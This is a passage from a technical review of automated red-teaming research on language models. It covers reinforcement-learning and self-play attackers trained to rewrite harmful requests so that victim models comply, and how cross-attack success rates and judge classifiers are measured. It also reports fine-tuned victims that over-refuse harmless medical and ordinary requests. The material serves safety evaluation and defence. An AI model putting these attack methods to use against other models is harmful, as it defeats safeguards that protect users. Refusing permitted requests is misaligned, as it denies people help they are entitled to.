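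Comparing every pair in a batch adds almost no computing time, because the attacker's probabilities and the rewards are already available. The pairwise loss also needs no starting guess for the constant. In a test on designing molecules, the original loss converged when that guess started at 10 but not when it started at 0.

Two further changes deal with unreliable scores. The same prompt can score differently each time because the victim's replies vary, so Kwon and colleagues skip pairs with similar rewards and, with their setting, compare two prompts only if one has at least 1.65 times the reward of the other. Prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 are too close to compare, but training compares both with a prompt whose reward is 0.1, which indirectly fixes how often the attacker should write each of them. The ideal solution stays the same as long as a chain of such comparisons links every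 pair of prompts.

The other change is a filter against gibberish. The classifier sometimes gives random text a score of 0.2 or 0.3, which is enough for an attacker to learn to produce it if it has found nothing that scores higher. Lee and colleagues discouraged gibberish by multiplying the reward by the whole prompt's probability under the reference model, which also penalises long prompts. Kwon and colleagues average the log-probabilities of only the seven least likely tokens in the prompt. If the average is too low, the prompt gets practically no reward. Otherwise, the reward depends only on the harm score.

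### Where the gain came from

Kwon and colleagues tested the loss and the filter separately. To count distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts, they grouped successes with an embedding similarity above 0.7.

| Treatment of unnatural prompts | Original loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Exclude prompts whose total log-probability is too low | 65 | 78 |
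| Exclude prompts whose least likely tokens are too improbable | 67 | 108 |

Ignoring pairs with similar rewards raised the last figure from 108 to 121. With the old treatment, the new loss added only six distinct attacks, while the new filter added 53 under the old loss. The filter therefore seems at least as important as the loss, which made a large difference only in combination with the filter. This also changes the attacker's target, which no longer favors the prompts to which the reference model assigns the highest probability.

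Another way to avoid guessing $Z$, besides the pairwise comparison, is to estimate it from each batch, as Bartoldson and colleagues had already described. Kwon and colleagues tried this with the batch average and the batch median, and found 106 and 110 distinct attacks respectively. They acknowledge that the pairwise loss does no better by itself, and that its advantage is letting them ignore unreliable comparisons.

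The size of Stable-GFlowNet's lead in the main experiment, 134 distinct attacks to about 18, depends on how one groups the prompts. In a run where the usual grouping gave 107 and 15, another grouping method gave 81 and 18. The new attacker also used about 1,500 different words, compared with 78 for the original.

Attacks counted as distinct can still be similar. In their comparison of methods, Kwon and colleagues print six examples of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, and all six ask for an amusing slogan, name or title for a disreputable business. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks covered seven categories of harm, compared with four for the original GFlowNet, but violent crime was the most common category for both.

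### The full cross-attack results

Kwon and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the victim on prompts from four methods and attacked each copy with nine methods. One of the nine, *preference training*, teaches an attacker to favour the more successful of two prompts. Another, Jailbreak-R1, is a larger attacker, with 8 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained with eight models. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the number of distinct successful attacks in brackets.

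| Attacker | Original victim | Fine-tuned on GFlowNet | Fine-tuned on Jailbreak-R1 | Fine-tuned on Rainbow Teaming | Fine-tuned on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 2.5% (21) | 0.5% (5) | 0.7% (7) | 0.9% (10) | 0.1% (1) |
| Imitation | 0.2% (2) | 0.1% (1) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Preference training | 0.5% (5) | 0.2% (2) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 91.7% (3) | 0.03% (0.3) | 0% (0) | 0.03% (0.3) | 0% (0) |
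| Novelty rewards | 36.8% (4) | 0.1% (1) | 0.03% (0.3) | 0.03% (0.3) | 0% (0) |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% (18) | 4.7% (5) | 19.9% (8) | 64.1% (14) | 0.03% (0.3) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% (75) | 3.0% (30) | 0.3% (3) | 4.8% (6) | 0.6% (6) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% (33) | 0.3% (3) | 0.5% (5) | 1.8% (18) | 0.2% (2) |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% (134) | 22.5% (43) | 56.3% (88) | 83.2% (110) | 0.8% (7) |

The victim fine-tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts blocked more than 99% of the attacks from every method. Stable-GFlowNet was also the most successful attacker against each of the other fine-tuned victims. Its number of distinct attacks fell from 134 to 43 against the victim fine-tuned on GFlowNet's narrower set of prompts, so that victim had learned to resist many attacks it had not seen.

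At least two entries look wrong. Rainbow Teaming's 66.1% would mean about 677 successes on the original victim, but elsewhere the paper counts only 38 successful prompts, or under 4%. Kwon and colleagues also report that the method's success rate fell from 66% to 2% when they changed the harm classifier, and most of that drop may come from the same error. Jailbreak-R1's six distinct attacks on the victim fine-tuned on Rainbow Teaming also seem too few. Nearly all of that attacker's other successes were distinct, so the expected number is about 49. Neither error affects the comparison between the two GFlowNet methods.

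### No direct comparison of the two methods

Kwon and colleagues cite Active Attacks and borrow much of its experimental design, including the attacker and one of the victims, but they don't test it, so their results can't show which method is better. Both methods beat the original GFlowNet in cross-attack tests, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because Kwon and colleagues used a newer version of Llama Guard and added public collections of harmful prompts to every victim's fine-tuning data. Ozcam and colleagues didn't compare their own GFlowNet attacker with either method.

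The two methods address different causes of repetition. A more stable loss helps the attacker reach its target distribution, but if a victim has 1,000 easy privacy weaknesses and 10 weaknesses involving hate, that target consists almost entirely of privacy prompts. Active Attacks changes the target by fine-tuning the victim between rounds, but it still relies on a guess for $Z$, and each new attacker has to learn to sample from the changed target. A developer could use the new loss and filter inside each round of Active Attacks, but neither group tried this.

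## What cross-attack success rates show

Yun and colleagues write that Active Attacks improves cross-attack success rate over the plain GFlowNet "from 0.07% to 31.28%", a gain of more than 400 times. These figures come from different attackers tested against different victims, not from one measurement before and after a change. Active Attacks succeeded with 31.28% of its prompts against a victim fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts, and the GFlowNet succeeded with 0.07% of its prompts against a victim fine-tuned on Active Attacks prompts.

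The full results for this victim, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, are easier to interpret:

| Attacker | Original victim | Victim fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts | Victim fine-tuned on Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 90.66% | 0.20% | 0.07% |
| Active Attacks | 77.38% | 31.28% | 0.81% |

Within a row, the attacker stays the same and only the victim changes. Fine-tuning on GFlowNet prompts cut the success rate of Active Attacks from 77% to 31%, so even that narrow set of prompts stopped about three in five of the attacks that would have worked. Fine-tuning on Active Attacks prompts cut it to under 1%, though that victim had trained against the same attacker. Both defences stopped nearly all of the GFlowNet's own attacks, so those results hardly distinguish the two.

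The design of Active Attacks also makes a lopsided result likely. Its first attacker is a plain GFlowNet, so its collection already contains the sort of prompts that a GFlowNet finds. Its later attackers train against victims that have learned to refuse those prompts, which prepares them to attack a victim fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts. The plain GFlowNet gets no comparable training against a victim fine-tuned on Active Attacks prompts. This isn't a problem for a developer who wants good training data, but it means the cross-attack rates mostly measure what four more rounds add to the first.

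### A ratio that depends on two prompts

The same comparison gives very different ratios for the four victims. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, in percentage points.

| Victim | Active Attacks against the GFlowNet defence | GFlowNet against the Active Attacks defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 31.28% ± 25.52 | 0.07% ± 0.09 | about 450 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 23.80% ± 7.15 | 0.00% ± 0.00 | undefined |
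| Gemma 3 (4B) | 26.17% ± 37.01 | 0.65% ± 0.12 | about 40 |
| Mistral (7B) | 31.32% ± 19.41 | 0.26% ± 0.17 | about 120 |
| Average | 28.14% ± 4.05 | 0.24% ± 0.00 | about 120 |

On average, Active Attacks leads on every victim by 24 to 31 percentage points. The ratio is much less stable because its denominator is close to zero. With 1,024 prompts in each of three runs, 0.07% corresponds to two successful prompts out of 3,072. One success would have made the ratio about 960, and three would have made it about 320.

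The ratio can rank methods in the wrong order. Kwon and colleagues report success rates of 22.53% for Stable-GFlowNet and 0.03%, or one prompt out of 3,072, for the plain GFlowNet, which gives a ratio of about 700. By this measure, Stable-GFlowNet would look better than Active Attacks on Qwen2.5, even though it succeeded less often against the GFlowNet defence, because one of the plain GFlowNet's prompts succeeded instead of two.

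How much does a rate near zero prove? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a rule from medical statistics: if none of $n$ independent trials fails, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. For a clean run of 1,024 prompts, that would be 0.3%. But prompts that resemble each other tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than independent ones. If they come in groups of $m$ with a correlation $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of prompts is roughly

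$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Kwon and colleagues' GFlowNet attacker produced only about 18 distinct attacks in its 1,024 prompts. If we treat these as 18 groups of 57 and use Kaur's illustrative value of $\rho=0.1$, the prompts carry about as much information as 155 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 2%. Active Attacks would still be far ahead, but we couldn't tell whether by a factor of 15 or 400.

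### What the averages hide

The spreads between runs are a bigger problem than the ratio. An attack success rate can't fall below zero, and this limits how widely three runs can vary around a given average. For an average of 26.17%, the largest possible standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\times 26.17=37.01$, which is exactly the published figure for Gemma 3. Only one set of results gives that value: two runs at 0% and one at 78.5%. (This assumes that Yun and colleagues divided by three when calculating the standard deviation, not by two. Other entries in their table, such as 66.67% ± 47.14, fit this formula exactly if two runs were at 100% and one at 0%.)

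In two of the three Gemma runs, the victim fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts blocked every prompt from Active Attacks, but in the third, nearly four in five succeeded. In every run, GFlowNet prompts succeeded about 0.5% to 0.8% of the time against the victim fine-tuned on Active Attacks prompts, so the GFlowNet had a slightly higher cross-attack success rate in two of the three runs.

The best-known figure, 31.28%, is also an average of three runs that differed widely. Given the standard deviation of 25.52, the lowest run must have been at most 13% and the highest between 62% and 67%. The three Llama 3.2 runs varied less, from about 14% to 34%.

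The GFlowNet attacker probably settled on a different set of prompts in each run, and some of these sets happened to cover the weaknesses that Active Attacks exploited. The plain GFlowNet would then sometimes produce an excellent defence and sometimes a poor one. Active Attacks produced a good one nearly every time, with an average defence rate of at least 97% against every attacker on every victim. This reliability seems a better reason to use the method than the factor of 400, because a developer who trains one attacker gets the result of a single run, not the average of several.

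Three runs are too few to measure reliability well. Kaur argues that when an attacker learns during a campaign, the whole campaign should count as one trial, rather than each prompt. By that standard, each cross-attack rate comes from three trials, not 3,072. If half of all newly trained attackers could break a defence, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three runs failed.

### Averages over weak opponents

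The two simplest attackers hardly ever succeeded, even against the original victims, so they add about 33 points to every victim's average defence rate. A victim would still score about 33% if all the other attacks succeeded. If Yun and colleagues had added ten more attackers as weak as these, victims without any fine-tuning would have averaged 76% instead of 40%.

The table below adds an average that excludes these two attackers and the one whose prompts the victim was fine-tuned on. It also gives the defence rate against the attacker with the highest average success. All figures are averages over the four victims.

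| Source of the fine-tuning prompts | Published average | Against other trained attackers | Against the hardest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original victim) | 39.6% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Examples only | 52.3% | 28.9% | 17.3% |
| Imitation | 55.8% | 34.0% | 23.3% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 63.6% | 45.0% |
| Novelty rewards | 82.9% | 66.3% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 82.9% | 71.9% |
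| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The order of the methods stays the same, but the gaps are much wider. Victims defended with the GFlowNet had a defence rate of 91%, compared with 99.7% for Active Attacks, but the hardest attacker succeeded against them with 28% of its prompts. On average, Active Attacks was the hardest attacker for victims fine-tuned on any other method's prompts, although some victims were more vulnerable to a different attacker. Victims defended with Active Attacks weren't tested against an equally strong attacker that they hadn't been trained against, so their 99.7% may partly reflect the lack of such an attacker.

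### The classifier as both trainer and judge

Llama Guard 2 provides the attacker's reward, selects the prompts for the collection and classifies attacks as successful or not. It also sorts the prompts by type of harm for the measure of variety. A mistake in one of these roles therefore tends to go unnoticed in the others.

The classifier counted the harmless question about treating tetanus as a successful attack under *specialised advice*. In the cross-attack test, a victim that explains the treatment therefore counts as defeated, and one that has learned to refuse counts as safe. A victim that refused every request would have a perfect defence rate. Such misclassifications favour Active Attacks both as an attacker and as a source of training data.

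Yun and colleagues introduce their work with insults and sexual content as examples of harm, but few of the attacks they print are of either kind. Among the 24 examples from the main experiments on four victims, nine concern crime, five weapons, four privacy, three specialised advice, two hate and one sexual content. The sexual example is a question about whether a certain attraction is wrong, and the printed part of the reply contains nothing erotic. None of the five weapons examples is about how to make a weapon, although the category covers only weapon creation. One is about the weaknesses of security checks with metal detectors. The examples aren't a random sample, so we can't calculate an error rate from them, but they suggest that the attacks cover fewer than the six kinds of harm counted.

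The choice of classifier also affects which prompts an attacker generates. When Yun and colleagues used HarmAug-Guard to reward the attacker, three of the six examples they printed were requests for insults, and two of those three were identical.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors distort a comparison. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful replies. If the judge recognises a share $t$ of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the expected attack success rate is

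$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

In one of their examples, two models are equally unsafe, with $\alpha=50\%$, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. If, for instance, it has $t=76\%$ and $f=16\%$ for one and $t=90\%$ and $f=30\%$ for the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Using the same judge for every model and checking its overall accuracy therefore don't guarantee a fair comparison.

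If only 0.07% of replies were classified as harmful, false alarms can't make up more than 0.07% of replies, so the classifier must have almost never mistaken this victim's refusals for harmful answers. The 31.28% rate is more doubtful than the 0.07% rate because false alarms are more likely when a victim answers, and the classifier has to tell a harmful answer from a harmless one on a sensitive subject.

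### How reliable are model judges?

In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 randomly chosen replies to attacks and agreed with each other on 93% of them. Three language models used as judges agreed with the experts on 89% to 97%, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels for 6,642 replies from four victim models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. One of them did worst on an attack that uses a judge's score to improve its prompts, which is also how a trained attacker learns.

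The two results are compatible because the studies chose their replies differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are common and easy to judge. If 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge catches 19 of them but also flags 49 harmless ones, it classifies 95% of the replies correctly, but only 28% of those it flags are harmful. An attack success rate counts flagged replies, so a judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still greatly inflate the rate.

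The share of flagged replies that were really harmful may have been about this low in the study. It lists 1,437 replies as harmful (22%) and 5,205 as harmless (78%), but swaps the two percentages. The counts are probably right, since the study also reports that the number of replies falls as the harm ratings rise. If only 22% of Active Attacks' successes were genuine, its 31.28% success rate would shrink to about 7%. This is only an illustration, because the 22% comes from a different judge and different attacks. Even so, 7% would be far above the GFlowNet's success rate in the other direction, so judge errors cast more doubt on the size of Active Attacks' lead than on whether it leads.

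Other studies also find large disagreements. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newly released judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% for two of the victims. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the replies could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that a judge missed. This matters for cross-attack tests because safety fine-tuning may change a victim's style, and two victims fine-tuned on different prompts may end up with different styles.

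### Two protocols

Yun and colleagues had each victim write its own refusals, whereas Kwon and colleagues describe pairing the prompts with a standard refusal. A standard sentence is easy for a victim to learn and for a classifier to recognise, so it would probably produce rates closer to zero. This is another reason not to compare cross-attack rates between the two papers.

Unlike Kwon and colleagues, Yun and colleagues don't count distinct successes in their cross-attack tests. Active Attacks' 78.5% success rate against the Gemma defence might therefore reflect hundreds of separate weaknesses or many versions of one. A developer also needs the count to judge how much there is to repair, because the success rate only measures how often the attacker gets through.

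### A stronger test

The most important change to these tests would be to train new attackers against the finished victim. In the tests so far, each attacker's training ends before it is tested against the defence, so its prompts are a fixed list. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that defences with strong results on fixed tests have failed once attackers could adapt to them.

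*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) shows that the choice of attack can change which defence looks better. It compares two ways of teaching a model to ignore prompt injections. One trains the model to give the same output with and without the injected text, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations just before it starts to reply. On one benchmark, fixed attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 4.4% of the time against the output method and 29.6% against the activation method. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each finished defence. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against the output method and 37.0% against the activation method, reversing the ranking. On a Gemma 4 model, both defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but neither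 held up against the new attackers.

This is particularly worth trying on Active Attacks, which works because each newly trained attacker finds weaknesses in a victim that has just learned to refuse all the known prompts. Yet no new attacker trains against the final victim, which has a defence rate of 99.7%. The variety of the prompts had levelled off after five rounds, which suggests that a sixth attacker might find little, but only an experiment could confirm this. Yun and colleagues needed about 23 hours to train their five attackers. If each new attacker had that same total budget, training three against the Active Attacks defence and three against the GFlowNet defence would take less than six days on similar hardware.

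If the new attackers failed, evaluators would need to know whether the attackers were any good. Kaur recommends first trying the attack method on a model known to have the weakness. If a method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, one failure divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine, and two independent failures divide them by 81. If the method instead breaks 85% of the acceptably safe models, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5, so a high attack success rate is not enough to make an attacker a good test.

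The attackers need some classifier to learn from, but a different one should count their successes, and it should see whole replies instead of the first 30 tokens. People should then label a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged replies. Adding more automated judges is no substitute for this, because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each victim and each method of attack. With those error rates, one can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

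$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{t-f}.$$

A measured rate of 31.28% from a judge that catches 80% of harmful replies would mean a true rate of 35% if the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, but only 19% if it wrongly flagged 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add the harmful replies the judge missed.

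Finally, a developer should test the victims on harmless requests before and after fine-tuning. Kwon and colleagues take an almost unchanged score on the MMLU exam as evidence that their fine-tuned victims don't simply refuse everything. But a victim could answer exam questions and still refuse a question about tetanus. XSTest, a public test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts. If a victim answered all of them, one could be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than about 1.2% of similar requests. The developer should add ordinary medical, legal and security questions, because the classifier's mistakes would teach a victim to refuse these.

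## 2025 and 2026: attacker and victim trained against each other

In Active Attacks, the victim learns only between rounds, after several hours of attacker training. *Self-play* removes most of that delay by training both models throughout, with opposing rewards. A prompt that the victim has just learned to refuse therefore soon stops earning the attacker a reward. The idea comes from programs such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. MART was a forerunner, but its attacker learned only by imitating its own successes, in four long rounds.

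### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to play both attacker and victim. In each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. It then acts as the victim and replies to the rewritten request. The model reasons before each move, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role.

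A classifier called WildGuard then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The victim gains for a harmless reply, and gains again for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. If each part is worth one point, the victim's rewards are:

| Prompt | Reply | Victim's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 |
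| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker's score is the negative of the victim's. The attacker also loses points if it rewrites a harmless request into a harmful one, or the reverse. Half of the requests are harmless, so a victim that refuses everything averages one point, while a victim that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones averages two.

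Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simpler game. A score $r$ between −1 and 1 rates each exchange, and a refusal scores exactly 0. The victim tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\;\max_{\text{victim}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The victim could get at least 0 by always refusing, so its average score cannot be lower. The attacker would switch to any prompt that scored below this average, so no such prompt can exist. Every prompt therefore scores at least 0, which Liu and colleagues count as safe.

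A victim that refuses everything also scores 0 on every prompt, so a useless model can satisfy this guarantee. The guarantee also covers only harm that the scoring model detects, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

One test uses WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes disguised harmful prompts and harmless prompts made to look harmful. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74% to 37%, while the share of these harmless prompts that the model answered fell only from 99% to 97%. Across four safety-tuned models, the average relative improvement on the safety tests was between 33% and 45%. The "up to 95%" in the paper's abstract seems to refer to one model's results on plain harmful requests, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

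WildGuard was also the judge in some of these tests, but the improvement doesn't depend on it. With a different judge, the success rate of attacks that another program refined over repeated tries fell from 22% to 11% on the 14-billion-parameter model. The success rate of attacks spread over a whole conversation fell only from 76% to 66%.

Self-play alone made the same model much worse at conversation, and its win rate against GPT-4o's answers fell from 37% to 21%. Liu and colleagues raised the win rate to 38% by mixing ordinary conversations into the training. The resulting model was somewhat less safe than the one trained by self-play alone, for which the WildJailbreak success rate had fallen to 27%.

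### Separate models and a different reward

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and victim. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a victim, and that training it in both roles teaches it contradictory lessons. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time.

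They also object to exactly opposed rewards. If the attacker wins whenever the victim replies badly, it can win by confusing the victim into writing gibberish, which teaches the victim little about harm. AdvGame rewards the attacker for a specific mistake instead. When the original request is harmful, the attacker wants the victim to comply. When the request is harmless, it wants the victim to steer away from the question. Gibberish does neither. (Under Self-RedTeam's rewards the problem is milder, because gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt gives the victim 0 points instead of −2.)

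AdvGame's judge doesn't give scores. It reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, because language models tend to compare replies more reliably than they score them. If $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the other, the victim's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{vic}}(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{vic}}(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

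where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the victim shifts probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one, relative to the reference model. The attacker has the same kind of loss for pairs of prompts. During training, both models' texts come from a running average of their recent versions, which changes more smoothly than the latest version does.

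Paulus and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B for disguised prompts from WildJailbreak and from HarmBench, another public collection.

| Victim | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
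| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% |

The attacker's learning mattered least, as the victim still became much safer when trained with an attacker that had learned only to write in the right format. Liu and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit from training the attacker. On WildJailbreak, their 14-billion-parameter victim failed 37% of the time after self-play and 51% after training on a fixed set of attacks, with ordinary conversations mixed into the training in both cases. Training the attacker therefore helps, but the choice of judge and the stability of training can matter more.

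Paulus and colleagues also ran several existing attack methods directly against the trained victims. One method that refines readable prompts succeeded 7% of the time on AdvGame's Qwen victim, compared with 45% on the original model. Attacks that add nonsense text still worked 25% of the time, down from 62%. The weaker protection against nonsense text is unsurprising, because AdvGame trains only on readable attacks.

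### Does a learning victim keep the attacks varied?

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed victim used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) tests the effect of self-play separately from that of a novelty penalty. It also trains a third model, an evaluator, to classify the victim's replies. The victim receives −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe, helpful answer. The evaluator learns from labels that several other models have voted on.

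The table compares attackers trained in four ways. The variety score combines how much the attacks vary in wording and in meaning. The last two columns show attack success rates on a weakly protected model and on the better protected Llama-3.1-8B.

| What learns | Novelty penalty | Variety | Weakly protected model | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
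| All three models | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker only | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker only | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Letting the other models learn preserved far more variety than the penalty did. The attacker with the least variety did best on the easy target but almost always failed on the harder one. These results come from the fourth round of training, however, and in the longer experiment described earlier, updating the victim only delayed the loss of variety.

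The evaluator's contribution is less certain. Training raised the accuracy of the version with 14 billion parameters from 97% to 98% and that of the version with 4 billion from 48% to 56%, so the smaller version still misjudged almost half of the test replies. The attack success rate against the largest victim nevertheless fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests.

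Self-play doesn't reliably prevent mode collapse, as Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found with their method AdvGRPO. It uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the attacker writes several prompts for the same harmful goal. Training compares each prompt's reward $r$ with the group's average $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\delta$:

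$$\text{advantage}=\frac{r-\mu}{\delta}.$$

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely. AdvGRPO has several rewards, including one for the harmfulness of the reply and one for the quality of the prompt. If harmfulness varies from 0 to 1 within a group but quality only from 0.80 to 0.84, adding the two scores before calculating the advantage means that quality hardly affects the result. AdvGRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward before combining them, so that both influence the result.

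It also trains the attacker alone at first, because otherwise the victim wins too easily and neither model learns much. In a test with three runs per version, skipping this step raised the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished victim from 22% to 32%. The rate without this step varied by 17 points between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

AdvGRPO's attackers were strong, and their attacks transferred well to other models. The best attacker, trained against GPT-4.1, succeeded on 91% of HarmBench's requests against that model and on 82% to 89% against three others. Models that had only been modified to stop refusing requests were much weaker attackers.

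Yet the attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods for keeping the attacker's word choices random, but one barely improved variety and the other left the main strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against several victims.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

All three teams that used Qwen2.5-7B as a victim also tested it on harmless prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures from Paulus and colleagues but measured the original model again. The table includes both measurements of the original model.

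| Victim | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, AdvGame study | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Original, AdvGRPO study | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
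| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

On XSTest's harmless prompts, AdvGame's share of answers fell 1.2 points from its baseline, and AdvGRPO's fell 2 points or not at all. AdvGRPO's final scores are much higher than AdvGame's, but most of that gap comes from differences in measurement, because the original model scored 82.4% in the AdvGame study and 95.6% in the AdvGRPO study.

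The larger AdvGRPO attacker produced a safer victim that also refused more harmless WildJailbreak prompts, about one in nine. Over-refusal was worse with AdvGame, which cut the share of these prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which fits their Qwen result but not this one. The same Llama victim did slightly better than the original model on XSTest, so one test for over-refusal isn't enough.

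### CHASE and attacks it had not seen

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a victim can resist attack methods absent from its training. The main experiment has only one cycle, in which an attacker is trained first and the victim is then trained on its successful attacks. A further experiment repeats the cycle twice. The victim is Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker has 14 billion parameters, starts without any examples of attacks, and is instructed only to rewrite a harmful request while keeping its intent.

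The attacker's reward is

$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\,I.$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ measures how specific the reply is, $c$ how convincing it is, and $I$ how fully it satisfies the original request. If the attacker drops the harmful part of a request and gets a detailed, convincing answer, the scores might be $s=c=0.9$ but $I=0.1$. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.1 gives a reward of 0.09, whereas averaging them would give 0.5. Multiplication therefore prevents an attacker from earning much by asking for something harmless.

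The victim's training has two stages. The first uses GRPO, with a reward of 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing. Refusals that give a reason or offer safe information get higher rewards. GRPO learns from differences between replies to the same prompt, but the victim refused almost all the plain requests and complied with almost all the rewritten ones, so the training signal was weak. After this stage, the victim refused only 48% of the rewritten requests.

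In the second stage, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many replies, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the victim on them, along with ordinary helpful answers and refusals of plain harmful requests. They used equal amounts of the three, so two thirds of the data were refusals, although they describe harmful and harmless examples as balanced one to one.

They tested the victim with five existing attack methods and 200 harmful requests from two collections. For comparison, they trained another victim in the same way on prompts from one of the five methods, which refines a prompt after each refusal. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are averages over the two collections. A refusal scores 0, and other replies score higher if they are specific and convincing.

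| Type of attack | Original victim | Trained on refined prompts | Trained on CHASE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refinement | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Search through many branches | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Mutation and selection | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

CHASE reduced the average score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for the other victim. Without the refinement attack, on which only the other victim had trained, the reductions across the remaining four methods are 51% and 9%. This is good evidence that what the victim learned from the attacker's prompts carries over to other attacks.

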